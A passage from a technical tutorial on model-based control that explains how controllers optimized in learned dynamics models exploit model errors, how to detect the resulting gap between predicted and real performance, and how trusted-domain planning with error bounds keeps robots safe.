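The argument tracks the overlap between the plant's and the model's state distributions. Both start from the same state, so the overlap is initially 1. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of it, so at least (1 − δ)^t remains after t steps. The part that doesn't overlap can change the expected reward at that step by at most 1, and summing the weighted differences gives the bound. The original version effectively adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step, even after all the probability has been misplaced.

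For N = 100 and δ = 0.001, the two bounds are 9.9 and 9.0. For δ = 0.1, they are 990 and 91, although no score can exceed 100. Both bounds grow roughly with the square of the horizon while δN is small. At δ = 0.001, extending the horizon from 10 steps to 100 raises the possible error from 0.09 to 9.0.

Lobel and Parr also show that, on the plant, the best policy under the model scores below the plant's best policy by at most twice this bound. The factor of two arises because the model's predicted score may be too low by the full bound for the plant's best policy and too high by the same amount for the policy that is best under the model. Optimization cannot invalidate the bound, because it holds for every policy at once, but δ must then cover every state and action, including those the calibration policy never tried.

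Physical systems usually have continuous states, so the error that matters is the distance between the predicted state and the true one. The usual estimate, given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), assumes a one-step error of at most e and dynamics that multiply the distance between two states by at most L per step. The error after k steps then grows roughly as eL^k/(L − 1). More exactly, it is at most e(1 + L + … + L^(k−1)). After 50 steps, this bound is about 1,164e for L = 1.1 but less than 10e for L = 0.9. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to models that also learn the reward, and finds that less sensitive dynamics, rewards and policies all tighten the bound.

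These errors add up because each prediction starts from the previous one. The safety filter described earlier evaluates f̂ at the measured state at every moment, so past errors do not enter its next calculation. Its margin therefore has to cover only the current residual and need not grow with the length of the run. However, a longer run gives the plant more time to reach a state where the residual exceeds r.

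### Reversed rankings

An error in the scores changes the engineer's decision only if it changes which controller comes out ahead. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, build their definition of exploitation on this. A model and a plant are exploitable, relative to a set of policies and a reward, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

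The two holding angles of the pendulum are such a pair. The definition doesn't involve an optimizer, whereas the usual sense of model exploitation, which *RENEW* (2026) also follows, does. Exploitation in the usual sense can happen without a reversed ranking, if the chosen policy is the best one but scores lower than predicted.

The main theorem concerns Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, and policies that may randomize their actions. It applies when the policy set contains an open subset, meaning that for at least one policy in the set, every policy with slightly different action probabilities is also in the set. Model and plant are then exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives all policies the same score.

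The proof compares the gradients of J and Ĵ. If some small change to a policy raises J and lowers Ĵ, then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that J and Ĵ rank in opposite order. Such a change exists unless the two gradients point the same way. If they point the same way throughout an open subset of policies, they do so everywhere, because J and Ĵ are both ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, and such functions cannot agree in one region and differ in another. J and Ĵ then rank all policies identically.

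An engineer therefore cannot avoid ranking errors by considering only good policies. The set of policies within any fixed distance of the best score contains an open subset, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies. If a model ranks any policies differently from the plant, it also reverses some pair of near-optimal policies.

### The safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a version with a tolerance ε, which here is a number and not the residual function. Model and plant are ε-exploitable if they disagree about some pair of policies and each prefers its own choice by more than ε. Adding the two inequalities shows that the scores of the two policies must be wrong by more than 2ε in total, so at least one is wrong by more than ε. If Lobel and Parr's bound is at most ε, this is impossible. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving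 for N gives the safe horizon

H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ))/2.

If the effective horizon N is at most H, no reversal is larger than ε. For ε = 1, which equals one step of full reward, the formula reduces to H = 1 + 1/√δ. This gives H = 11 for δ = 0.01 and about 32.6 for δ = 0.001, so making the model ten times as accurate only about triples the allowed horizon.

A plant with two states shows that the formula cannot be improved in general. The first state gives a reward of 1 per step. The second gives no reward, and the plant can never leave it. In the first state, action A always keeps the plant there, while action B moves it to the second state with probability δ. The model has the two actions swapped. With δ = 0.01, its one-step predictions are off by one percentage point, but the optimizer always chooses B. At an effective horizon of 100 steps, that policy scores 50.3 on the plant,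 compared with 100 for always choosing A.

In other cases the formula allows much larger reversals than actually occur. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared a three-state plant with several models at an effective horizon of 10, using policies with a single adjustable parameter. A model with δ = 0.81 produced reversals of at most 0.66, where the formula allows 8.8. Another with δ = 0.64 produced reversals of up to 4.35, where the formula allows 8.5. A third with δ = 0.14 produced none, where the formula allows 5.6. Its errors weakened the effect of every action without changing which action was better. The direction of the errors can therefore matter more than their size.

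### How far the theorem reaches

Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave continuous states to future work. The obstacle is the distance measure itself, because total variation distance ignores how close two states are. If a deterministic plant moves to an angle of 0.500 and the model predicts 0.501, the two distributions do not overlap, so δ = 1 and the safe horizon is only 1 + ε. Random disturbances make the measure less strict. With normal noise of standard deviation s and a prediction error of e, δ is about 0.4e/s, so getting δ down to 0.01 requires prediction errors below s/40.

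The theorem also depends on having a continuous range of policies. An engineer who compares a few fixed controllers may see no reversal. Bhamidipaty and colleagues construct a task with two states and three policies. One policy earns the reward in both states, one in only one state, and one in neither. Every model ranks these policies correctly, whatever its errors. The researchers know of no general condition that identifies such cases.

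The theorem establishes that a reversed pair exists, but it gives neither the probability that an optimizer will end up with the worse member of that pair nor a minimum loss if it does. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which plans with a learned model, showed only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one simulated swing-up task. The paper attributes this to short plans and replanning at every step. The theorem is therefore a reason not to assume that an accurate model ranks controllers correctly, but the likely loss has to be estimated by other means.

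### When acting on the estimate costs little

In linear-quadratic control, the loss is provably small. The plant is x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, where w_t is random noise, and the cost is the long-run average of a quadratic function of the state and the input. Under the certainty equivalence principle, an engineer estimates A and B and computes the controller that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) show in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that if both estimates are within η of the true values and η is small enough, this controller's cost exceeds the optimal cost by at most Cη², where C depends on the plant and the cost function.

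The one-dimensional case is easy to compute. The plant is x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, where the noise w_t has variance 1. The cost is the average of x² + u², and the controller is u = −kx. The engineer knows the effect of the input exactly but underestimates the coefficient of x_t, whose true value is 1.

| Coefficient in the model | Chosen gain k | Predicted cost | Cost on the plant | Excess over the best |
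|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.618 | 1.618 | 1.618 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.538 | 1.484 | 1.640 | 0.022 |
| 0.8 | 0.462 | 1.370 | 1.707 | 0.089 |

Doubling the model error makes the excess cost about four times as large, as the theorem predicts. The gap between predicted and actual cost about doubles, from 0.156 to 0.337, but is much larger than the excess cost in both rows. The predicted cost is therefore far too low, although the chosen controller is nearly optimal. In the model with coefficient 0.9, a gain of 0.538 has a lower cost than a gain of 0.618, but the order is reversed on the plant. Here this reversal raises the actual cost by little more than 1%.

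The guarantee covers much smaller errors than those in the table. With the constants in Mania and colleagues' general theorem, it applies to this plant only if η is below about 0.0009. Certainty equivalence does fail if the model error is large enough. If the plant's coefficient were 1.5 and the model's 0.85, the chosen gain would be just under 0.5, so the closed loop would multiply the state by slightly more than 1 at each step and the cost would be infinite. Mania and colleagues compare their result with a robust controller by Dean and colleagues. That controller's guaranteed excess cost is proportional to η instead of η², but it tolerates larger errors, and Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness is important when the model error is moderate.

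The loss is small partly because the cost changes smoothly with the gain and is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the gain raises the cost only in proportion to the square of that error. In the two-state example above, the best policy always takes the same action, and the score falls at a nonzero rate as the policy shifts towards the other action. A small model error there makes the optimizer switch from always taking one action to always taking the other, and for small δ the loss is proportional to δ.

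It also depends on the absence of constraints. Suppose the engineer of the one-dimensional plant wants to use as little input as possible while keeping the variance of x at or below 1.2. The best controller for the model then puts the predicted variance at exactly 1.2. With a model coefficient of 0.9, the chosen gain is 0.492 and the variance on the plant is 1.35. With a coefficient of 0.99, the variance on the plant is 1.212. Any underestimate of the coefficient breaks the limit, and for small errors the excess is proportional to the error. Safety conditions are constraints of this kind, so a controller that needs no margin for good average performance may still need one for safety.

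Finally, the plant in this theorem is linear, and the engineer knows that it is. If the estimates of A and B are within η of their true values, the model's prediction is wrong by at most η(‖x‖ + ‖u‖) at every state and input, so the relative error cannot become large in an unexplored region. The crude pendulum model lacks this guarantee. Its error in the gravity term grows from about 0.06% at half a radian to 27% at two radians, and an engineer could not detect this growth from data collected within half a radian.

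## Look for signs that a controller exploits its model

An engineer needs measurements from the plant, or from a trusted simulator of it, to find out how much a particular controller loses by exploiting its model. A bound only limits how large that loss could be. Overall scores are the easiest to compare, but residuals and individual states are more useful for finding the cause.

### Compare predicted and realized scores

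The engineer runs the optimized controller π̂ on the plant and in the model from the same initial states, and computes the gap Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂). For a safety guarantee, the score can be the smallest value of the barrier function h along the run. In the hand-solved example with the filter on and starting at x = 0.5, the model predicts that x only rises, so the predicted minimum is 0.5. On the plant, x reaches zero after 0.33 seconds, so a single run is enough to reveal the problem. In milder cases, the gap is more informative than a count of unsafe runs. A controller with a predicted minimum of 0.5 and a realized minimum of 0.05 is still safe, but model error has removed nine tenths of the predicted clearance.

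To tell whether a gap between predicted and real scores comes from exploitation, the engineer needs to measure the same gap for a controller that the optimizer did not choose, such as the calibration policy, because a model may overestimate every controller's score by the same amount. In the pendulum task with the two holding angles, the model underestimated the torque by 0.17 on average and by 1.02 at the optimizer's choice, so about 0.85 of the error came from optimization.

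The realized scores also need comparing with each other. Suppose the predicted success rate rises from 50% to 90% during optimization. If the real rate rises from 50% to 70%, the model overstated a real improvement. If the real rate instead falls to 40%, the model ranked the two controllers in the wrong order, which is exploitation as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines it.

A small number of robot trials may not reveal a large gap between predicted and actual success rates. If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 56% to 94%, so the trials can't rule out a predicted rate of 90%. Averaging can also hide errors, because those in opposite directions cancel. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested a learned video model as a substitute for robot trials in 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The model's predicted success rates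 were 0.42 percentage points too high on average, but the mean absolute error was 7.08 points.

*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes checking whether the model ranks policies in the same order as the real robot does. A high rank correlation supports using the model to choose between those policies, but the correlation stays the same if the model overestimates every success rate by 20 percentage points.

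A model can predict a policy's success rate correctly even if the policy fails differently in the model than in reality. *WorldFailBench* (2026) therefore also compares the stage of the task at which each policy fails in the model and in reality. It then checks whether the model reproduces drops in the real success rate between pairs of nearby conditions.

### Compare residuals under the old and new controllers

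If scores indicate a problem, residuals can help the engineer determine whether the change of controller caused it. The engineer computes the largest residual in each new run and counts how many of these exceed the calibrated bound r. If the true coverage is 90%, six or more of 20 new runs would exceed r only about 1% of the time.

The direction of the residual matters as well as its size. Dividing ∇h·ε by ‖∇h‖ gives the part of the residual that changes h, and a negative value means that the plant is moving towards the unsafe set faster than the model predicts. In the hand-solved example, the calibration input is −0.3, so this quantity is 0.3(2+x). It is positive at every safe state, which means that the plant was safer than predicted during calibration. With the filter, the same quantity at x = 0.5 is −2.73. The conformal score would have shown only that the residual grew, whereas the sign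 shows that a previously harmless error now drives the plant out of the safe set. More generally, if this quantity has mixed signs under the calibration policy but is mostly negative under the new one, that suggests the optimizer has selected for harmful errors.

This check can miss small errors that have large consequences. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) notes that predicted and real trajectories can diverge quickly after a contact, even if the model's single-step error is small. A gripper that closes a few millimetres to one side of its predicted position may miss the object. The check can also raise a false alarm, since a large residual in a direction that affects neither the score nor the safety condition is harmless.

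### Track the gap during optimization

An engineer can save the controller at intervals during optimization and test each version in the model and on the plant. This shows whether the gap between predicted and realized scores was there from the start, which testing only the final controller can't show. A fixed bias in the model gives a roughly constant gap. If the controller is exploiting the model, the predicted score keeps rising while the realized score flattens or falls, and further optimization from that point is wasted or harmful.

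This requires plant runs throughout the search, and some of the tested controllers may be unsafe. The signal also disappears once the model predicts success in every run, because the predicted score can't rise further even though the controller may still be changing. If the engineer keeps the version with the best realized score, the optimizer's curse applies to that score too, so the chosen version needs fresh test runs.

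### Find where the gap arises

If the gap comes from a few states, the engineer knows where to collect data or restrict the controller. One way to locate it is to update the forecast during a recorded run. Let F_t be the reward earned on the plant up to step t plus the score that the model predicts for the rest of the run, starting from the plant's actual state at step t. At the start F_0 is the model's prediction, and at the end F_T is the realized score, so

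F_0 − F_T = Σ (F_t − F_{t+1}), summed over t from 0 to T − 1.

Each term is the drop in the forecast over one step, and the terms add up to the whole gap. Suppose a model predicts a 90% chance that a robot will pick up a cup. The forecast is 88% when the gripper reaches the cup and 20% after the gripper has closed, and the attempt then fails. The forecast fell by 68 of the 90 points while the gripper closed. If the plant has random disturbances, some drops are due to chance, so the engineer should average over many runs.

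Restarting the model from recorded states also helps separate a local error from an accumulated one. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot fails at its task. When the model predicts the whole run from the beginning, it wrongly predicts success. When it starts close to the decisive moment, it correctly predicts the failure. The model in this example can represent the failure, but over the longer prediction its predictions drift from the real scene before reaching that moment.

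A peak in these drops isn't proof of exploitation, because many tasks succeed or fail at a single moment and any model error will show up there. Many small errors may leave no peak. The drop can also come late. If the model keeps predicting success after a missed grasp, the whole drop appears at the end of the run, and the engineer has to use the residuals to find the step where the prediction first went wrong.

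### Early experiments

Control researchers knew of the problem well before they trained controllers in neural-network models. In 1996, Schneider contrasted the simplest approach, which treats the learned model as correct, with a method that used the model's uncertainty to avoid catastrophic failures during learning. Treating a learned model as an accurate description of the plant causes an error that Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) called model bias. Their method, PILCO, fitted a probabilistic model and carried its uncertainty through the long-term predictions used to choose a controller.

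*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives a clear example. The task is a shooting game in which the player must dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task. The researchers recorded 10,000 games played at random, then trained one neural network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a linear controller with 1,088 parameters that survived as long as possible inside this learned game.

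In early experiments, the search found controllers that moved so that the monsters never fired during some runs. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this to the controller visiting states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller also took the predicting network's internal state as input, which made it easier for the search to find ways of manipulating that state.

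The model outputs a probability distribution over several possible next frames, and a temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one over 100 real games. The ± figures give the spread of the scores.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1893 |
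| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

Random play scored 210 ± 108 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect predicted scores had learned nothing useful.

At a temperature of 0.10 the model almost never draws an unlikely outcome, such as a monster starting to fire. No fireballs appear whatever the controller does, so almost any controller scores close to the maximum. This explains the huge gap at that temperature, and the search didn't need to find a clever trick to produce it. At higher temperatures fireballs do appear, and a trick that depends on one exact response from the model works only some of the time. That lowers the trick's average score and makes ordinary dodging more competitive. With too much randomness, the player in the model sometimes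 dies whatever it does, so the scores give the search less information about which controllers are better. The controller trained at 1.30 was more cautious and its scores varied less, but its average was lower.

The table also shows why an engineer shouldn't choose a setting based on the smallest gap alone. The gap was smallest at 1.30, where the model's forecast was almost exactly right, but the controller trained at 1.15 survived about 45% longer in the real game.

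Two other studies tested neural-network models on simulated control tasks. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach and colleagues (2018) alternated between collecting data, fitting a model and improving a policy inside it. Policies tended to exploit regions where the model had too little data, and training became unstable, so the researchers used several models at once. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert and colleagues (2020) compared models' one-step prediction accuracy with the performance of controllers that planned with them. More accurate prediction did not always go with better control. A model can be accurate on average but wrong in the few states that decide the task, or inaccurate in many states that the controller never needs.

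### Robot policies trained in video models

Recent studies train robot policies in much larger models, which generate video of what a robot's camera would see after each action. The policies are often vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

Jiang and colleagues tracked the gap while they trained such a policy on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks that served as the plant. They fitted the video model to 1,500 runs of the original policy and then improved the policy inside the model. The success rate in the model could keep rising while the rate in LIBERO lagged behind. After they refitted the model with 1,000 runs of the improved policy, the two rates moved closer together.

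They also tested whether the model simply needed more data. With 1,500 runs of the original policy, the final success rate averaged 75.8% over two groups of tasks. Another 1,000 runs of the same policy raised it to 77.5%, while 1,000 runs of the improved policy raised it to 82.5%. They don't report the spread across training runs, so the 1.7-point gain may be noise. The larger gain fits the explanation that the original data did not cover the states and actions of the new policy.

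However, new data don't always close the gap between predicted and actual results. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) measured this gap for two planners that used the same learned model in a simulated maze. The gradient-based planner follows the network's derivatives to improve its actions, while the cross-entropy method samples many action sequences and concentrates on the best. Both try to minimize the predicted distance to a goal, and the gap is the actual distance minus the predicted one. Over 50 test cases, the gap grew as the gradient-based planner proceeded, and the actual distance hardly improved. The cross-entropy method had almost no gap. An engineer who validates a model with one optimizer therefore can't assume it is safe to use with another.

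Agrawal and colleagues then ran the gradient-based planner's actions in the simulator and retrained the model on the results. This did not shrink the gap, and on two other tasks the planner's success rate stayed at 76% and 80%. Training the model on inputs changed slightly to make its predictions as wrong as possible did shrink the gap. It also made the predicted distance vary more smoothly with the actions, which suggests that the planner had been following misleading derivatives. New data may have helped Jiang and colleagues more because their training method uses the outcomes of sampled runs rather than the video model's derivatives.

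One measure can also improve without the other. In the maze, retraining on the planner's own actions raised the success rate from 68% to 88% even though the gap did not shrink. The planner could correct some of its mistakes in the success tests because it replanned as it went.

Some models overstate success even before any optimization. *DreamTrue* gave its models fixed action sequences from four policies and compared the predicted outcomes with those in a conventional simulator. For the baseline models, the best-fitting line puts the predicted success rate at 8.7% when the true rate is zero and at 91.4% when it is 90%. The overstatement is largest for the worst policies because the models predict success for grasps that actually fail. A likely reason, given by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond the Happy Path*, is that successful demonstrations dominate the training data, which therefore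 contains few examples of objects slipping or tipping over. Optimizing a policy against such a model could therefore produce careless grasps, but *DreamTrue* did not test this because its policies were fixed.

More accurate models have also led to better policies. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), training in a model that had not been adapted to a group of object-handling tasks raised the success rate by 0.8 percentage points. Training in two models that predicted those tasks better raised it by 13.8 and 33.4 points. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compared a model trained to respond more faithfully to the robot's actions with one trained on expert data. On four real-robot tasks, policies from the more faithful model had success rates 12 to 24 points higher, with each rate measured over 25 trials. These results are consistent with Lambert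 and colleagues, since the models improved on the tasks and actions that the policies needed.

### Cases where the gap stays small

In practice, controllers do not always exploit their models. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained a video model on data from a single policy that played with objects on its own, and used it to predict the success rates of a varied set of other policies. With 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.88. This is evidence that a model can generalize to new controllers, but nobody had optimized those policies against the model.

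Other studies did optimize inside the model and then tested on physical robots. *World4RL* (2025) reports an average success rate of 93.3% over six tasks, with 20 trials per task and the same starting scene each time. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so the model can have overstated that average by at most 6.7 points. Its training data for each task included 50 expert demonstrations, 50 runs of a pre-trained policy and 50 runs of a random one, so the data probably contained many failures. Jiang and colleagues' policies improved from 51.1% to 80.0% on one robot arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on another. The model could have greatly overstated success on the second arm, but both results show that a policy can benefit from an imperfect model.

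*Dream-MPC* measured the small gap on its swing-up task, with a simulated two-link pendulum, using ten test episodes for each of three training runs. The paper suggests that the gap is small because short plans limit how far errors can add up and because replanning from the latest observation lets the controller correct earlier mistakes.

The planner also did little optimizing. It took one gradient step on each of five 15-step candidate plans, which requires 75 model evaluations, while an earlier gradient-based planner in the same comparison used 120,000. A smaller search has fewer chances to find the model's errors, so the result may not hold for a planner that searches more. The result also comes from one task, and the paper notes that models of other environments may be less accurate.

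On a harder task, making a simulated dog run, *Dream-MPC* examined the predictions of long-term return that a planner relies on beyond the end of its plan. One established method's predictions were too high early in training and too low at the end, so averaging the error over all of training would have understated it. When the researchers trained the same method without its planner, its predictions were close to the returns its own policy achieved, so comparing predicted and realized scores would have revealed no problem. But when they gave it runs from a much stronger policy, it predicted nearly the same return for all of them, far below what they achieved. The gap had stayed small during training because the method's own policy never took the better actions that the model undervalued.

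## Keep the controller where data support the model

A measured gap applies only to the controller the engineer tested. A regional residual bound doesn't depend on the controller, but to rely on one, the engineer has to prove that the bound holds throughout the region and that the closed loop cannot leave the region. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) proves both, under assumptions, for robots that follow planned paths.

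### A bound for every point of a region

The method works in discrete time, so f(x,u) is now the plant's next state and f̂(x,u) is the model's prediction of it. Knuth and colleagues assume that the residual has a Lipschitz constant L on the region, so the residual changes by at most L·d between two state-input pairs a distance d apart. If the model is wrong by 0.1 at a training point, it is wrong by at most 0.1 + L·d a distance d away.

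A single number for the whole region uses the worst case of both terms. Let b be the largest distance from any point of the region to the nearest training point, and let e be the largest error at a training point. Then, everywhere in the region,

‖f(x,u) − f̂(x,u)‖ ≤ ε, where ε = L·b + e.

Knuth and colleagues illustrate this with a plant that has one state and no input, and a linear model of it on the interval from −1 to 2. There L = 0.1919, b = 0.3633 and e = 0.1161, so ε = 0.1919 × 0.3633 + 0.1161 ≈ 0.186. The gaps between data points contribute 0.070 and the model's misfit at the data points 0.116. More data would mainly reduce the first part, while reducing the second requires a better model.

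For real tasks, the engineer discards training points with unusually large errors, then defines the trusted domain D as all state-input pairs within a distance R of some remaining training point. This makes b at most R. If the data are sparse, D is small or disconnected unless the engineer accepts a larger R and a looser bound.

L has to be valid on all of D, and a value from a smaller region can be far too low. For the acceleration error of the crude pendulum model, L is about 0.155 within half a radian of upright, but 8.6 within two radians. At zero torque, the error is 0.004 at half a radian. An engineer who used L = 0.155 to extend that to two radians would compute a bound of 0.004 + 0.155 × 1.5 = 0.24, but the actual error there is 3.6. Estimating L therefore requires measurements throughout D, and the bound can't justify operating outside D.

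### Why the plant stays inside

The planner shrinks the region by ε on all sides and plans only within what remains. In the one-dimensional example, this leaves the interval from −0.81 to 1.81. If the model predicts that the next state is 1.80, the true next state is at most 1.99, which is still inside the original region. If it predicted 1.90, the true state could be 2.09, which is outside the original region, where the bound no longer holds.

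Small errors would add up over many steps if the robot just replayed the planned inputs. Before each step, the controller therefore measures the actual state and solves for the input that, according to the model, leads exactly to the next planned state. If the robot is within ε of the current planned state and its state-input pair lies in D, the model's error in that step is at most ε, so the robot arrives within ε of the next planned state. The same reasoning applies at each later step. Because the run starts at the planned initial state, the robot stays within ε of the plan, however long the plan is. To guarantee that the robot hits nothing, the planner keeps every planned state more than ε away from obstacles.

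This argument is not circular, because the engineer fixes D, then computes ε from D and the data, before planning. The plan therefore cannot affect ε, whereas a calibrated safety filter changes the residuals that its margin has to cover. The bound at each step implies that the plant is inside D at the next step, without assuming that the whole run is safe. A planner can still choose paths on which the model is too optimistic, but it gains at most ε per step.

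One part of the proof is incomplete. D contains pairs of states and inputs, and feedback changes both. Shrinking D by ε allows for the deviation in the state, and the planner checks that the corrected input respects the actuator limits, but it doesn't check that the corrected pair remains in D. If the state deviates by 0.1 and the input by 0.2, the pair has moved by 0.22. This matters little when the data cover all admissible inputs, but it can matter when they follow an expert's inputs. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) shrinks the domain by the tracking error plus the largest feedback correction, which fixes this problem.

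### Tests on a quadrotor and a robot arm

Knuth and colleagues simulated a two-dimensional test system, a quadrotor with six states and six inputs, and an arm with seven joints. The baseline was a similar planner that ignored the trusted domain and didn't check whether a suitable feedback input existed. The table gives the largest deviation from the plan during a run, averaged over 70, 100 and 25 runs respectively, with the worst run in parentheses.

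| Plant | Bound ε | Trusted domain, with feedback | Trusted domain, no feedback | Baseline, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test system | 0.215 | 0.099 (0.199) | 12.84 (20.92) | 8.75 (15.21) |
| Quadrotor | 0.134 | 0.003 (0.008) | 0.020 (0.040) | 10.59 (153.26) |
| Arm | 0.111 | 0.010 (0.038) | 0.036 (0.142) | 0.090 (1.265) |

Every run that combined the trusted domain with feedback stayed within ε. (The paper's text gives 0.011 instead of 0.008 for the quadrotor's worst run, but both are well below the bound.) On the test system, plans inside the domain went as badly wrong as the baseline's when the robot replayed them without feedback, so staying near the data was not enough.

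The baseline's plans left the region where the model was accurate, and feedback computed from an inaccurate model can do harm. The quadrotor baseline deviated by 10.6 on average with feedback but 4.3 without it. On the arm, the baseline found its plans in 0.17 seconds instead of 1.55, and the researchers suspect it was exploiting wrong predictions outside the domain. A worse model does not explain the baseline's failures. For the test system and the quadrotor, the researchers ran the baseline both with the same model and with one trained on all the data, and reported the lower of the two errors. For the arm, the baseline used a model trained on all the data.

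The researchers also added obstacles. The quadrotor had no collisions in 500 runs with different plans, and the arm had none in 20 runs moving from below a table to above it. The baseline's plan led to a collision in an example for each robot. The arm's largest deviation was 0.107, just under its bound of 0.111. The quadrotor's bound was much looser, at more than ten times its largest deviation in the runs without obstacles. This worsens performance because the planner must keep the quadrotor 0.134 away from every obstacle when 0.011 would have been enough.

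### What the bound costs

The engineer has to estimate L. Knuth and colleagues draw random pairs of points from D, compute how steeply the residual changes between the points in each pair, and keep the steepest slope from each batch of pairs. Extreme value theory describes how these maxima are distributed as the batches grow. If they follow a reverse Weibull distribution, its finite upper limit is the Lipschitz constant L. The researchers fit this distribution to the maxima and add an allowance for fitting error to get an estimate that should exceed the true L with a chosen probability.

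The paper sets the probability that the estimate of L is high enough at 97.5%. The method also needs two Lipschitz constants of the learned model, so the probability that all three estimates are high enough is 0.975³, or about 93%. This probability applies to the estimates, not to individual runs. If the estimates are high enough, every plan is safe for its whole length, but if L is too low, many plans may be unsafe.

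The 93% is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. The researchers test whether the fitted distribution matches the observed maxima, but passing the test means only that they found no clear mismatch. If the residual is steep in one millionth of D by volume, there is only about a one in 1,000 chance that any of 1,000 random samples lands there, and the fit would look fine if none did. On a physical robot, it may also be hard to collect independent samples from all over D safely.

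Covering a region with data becomes impractical in high dimensions. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 over a ten-dimensional cube of side 1 needs about 10¹⁰ points, and the centre of each grid cell is still 0.16 from the nearest point. The quadrotor has twelve dimensions, counting states and inputs, so its nine million training points would form a grid with fewer than four points along each dimension. The bound was still usable because L was only about 0.2. The arm has fourteen dimensions, but 2,475 training points were enough because they lay along and around an expert's movements and the planner stayed close to those points. The method therefore works best when the new task resembles the recorded ones.

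L must also be below 1. Since b is at most R, the bound ε is at most L·R + e. The shrunken domain is guaranteed to contain points only if R is larger than this, which requires R > e/(1 − L), or R > 0.144 in the one-dimensional example. If L is 1 or more, the error bound grows at least as fast as the domain, and the procedure reports failure. A shorter time step helps because the plant and the model have less time to diverge within one step.

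Finally, the feedback law needs at least as many inputs as states, so that it can return the system to any nearby planned state in one step. Many robot arms meet this condition if the controller commands joint velocities. The pendulum doesn't, because it has two states and one torque input.

### Fewer inputs and noisy plants

Chou and colleagues remove the condition on the number of inputs. Their controller doesn't return to the plan in one step but reduces the deviation gradually, at a rate λ if the model is exact. Deviating from the plan moves the plant away from the point where the planner evaluated the error bound, and the feedback correction moves the input away too, so the possible model error grows with the deviation. In the simplest case, with ordinary distances, the deviation η obeys

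η̇ ≤ −λη + L(1 + δ)η + c,

where c is the error bound at the planned point and δ is the largest feedback correction per unit of deviation. If λ is larger than L(1 + δ), the bound on η settles at c/(λ − L(1 + δ)). With λ = 1, L = 0.2, δ = 1 and c = 0.06, that is 0.1. With L = 0.5, the error can grow as fast as the feedback removes it, and the bound increases without limit. The planner accounts for this growth in advance and rejects any path whose possible deviations would leave D or reach an obstacle.

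Chou and colleagues applied the method to systems with up to 22 states, the largest being a deformable-object manipulation task. Like the first version, the method assumes a deterministic plant and noiseless training data. With noise, two measurements at almost the same state and input can give different results, so the slope between them can be arbitrarily steep and the estimate of L becomes infinite.

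Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning*, therefore bound the size of the error directly. They train a second neural network to predict the largest error, including noise, at each state and input, and use extreme value theory to estimate how far the true error can exceed that prediction anywhere in D. They add this estimate to the network's output to get the bound. The noise must have a finite maximum, and the samples must still be independent draws from D. For a small physical quadrotor, they used widely spaced points from recorded flights, and these points are only approximately independent.

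They flew each of 20 plans three times on this quadrotor. The average deviation was 0.066 and the largest 0.121, and every run stayed within its computed bound. Plans from a baseline that ignored the error bounds and the domain led to an automatic shutdown in every run, because the drone strayed more than 0.2 from its path. On a wheeled robot, the planner found no paths across a patch of artificial rough terrain, where the predicted error was large, and none of its 24 runs hit an obstacle. Another planner kept the nominal path clear of obstacles but ignored possible deviations. The robot tracked its plans about equally well, but 6 of its 15 runs ended in a collision. This comparison isolates the benefit of the error bound better than the comparison with the baseline does, because the two planners' paths were similarly easy to follow.

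*Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) makes a stronger assumption about the plant instead. It treats the dynamics as linear apart from a random disturbance of unknown distribution, and plans from sample trajectories. If the disturbance doesn't depend on the state or the input, data collected under one controller are informative about the plant's behavior under another. The paper justifies the linear model by noting that feedback can cancel the nonlinear terms of many robots. However, exact cancellation requires knowing those terms, and any error in estimating them acts as a disturbance that depends on the state.

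### Enlarge the region as data arrive

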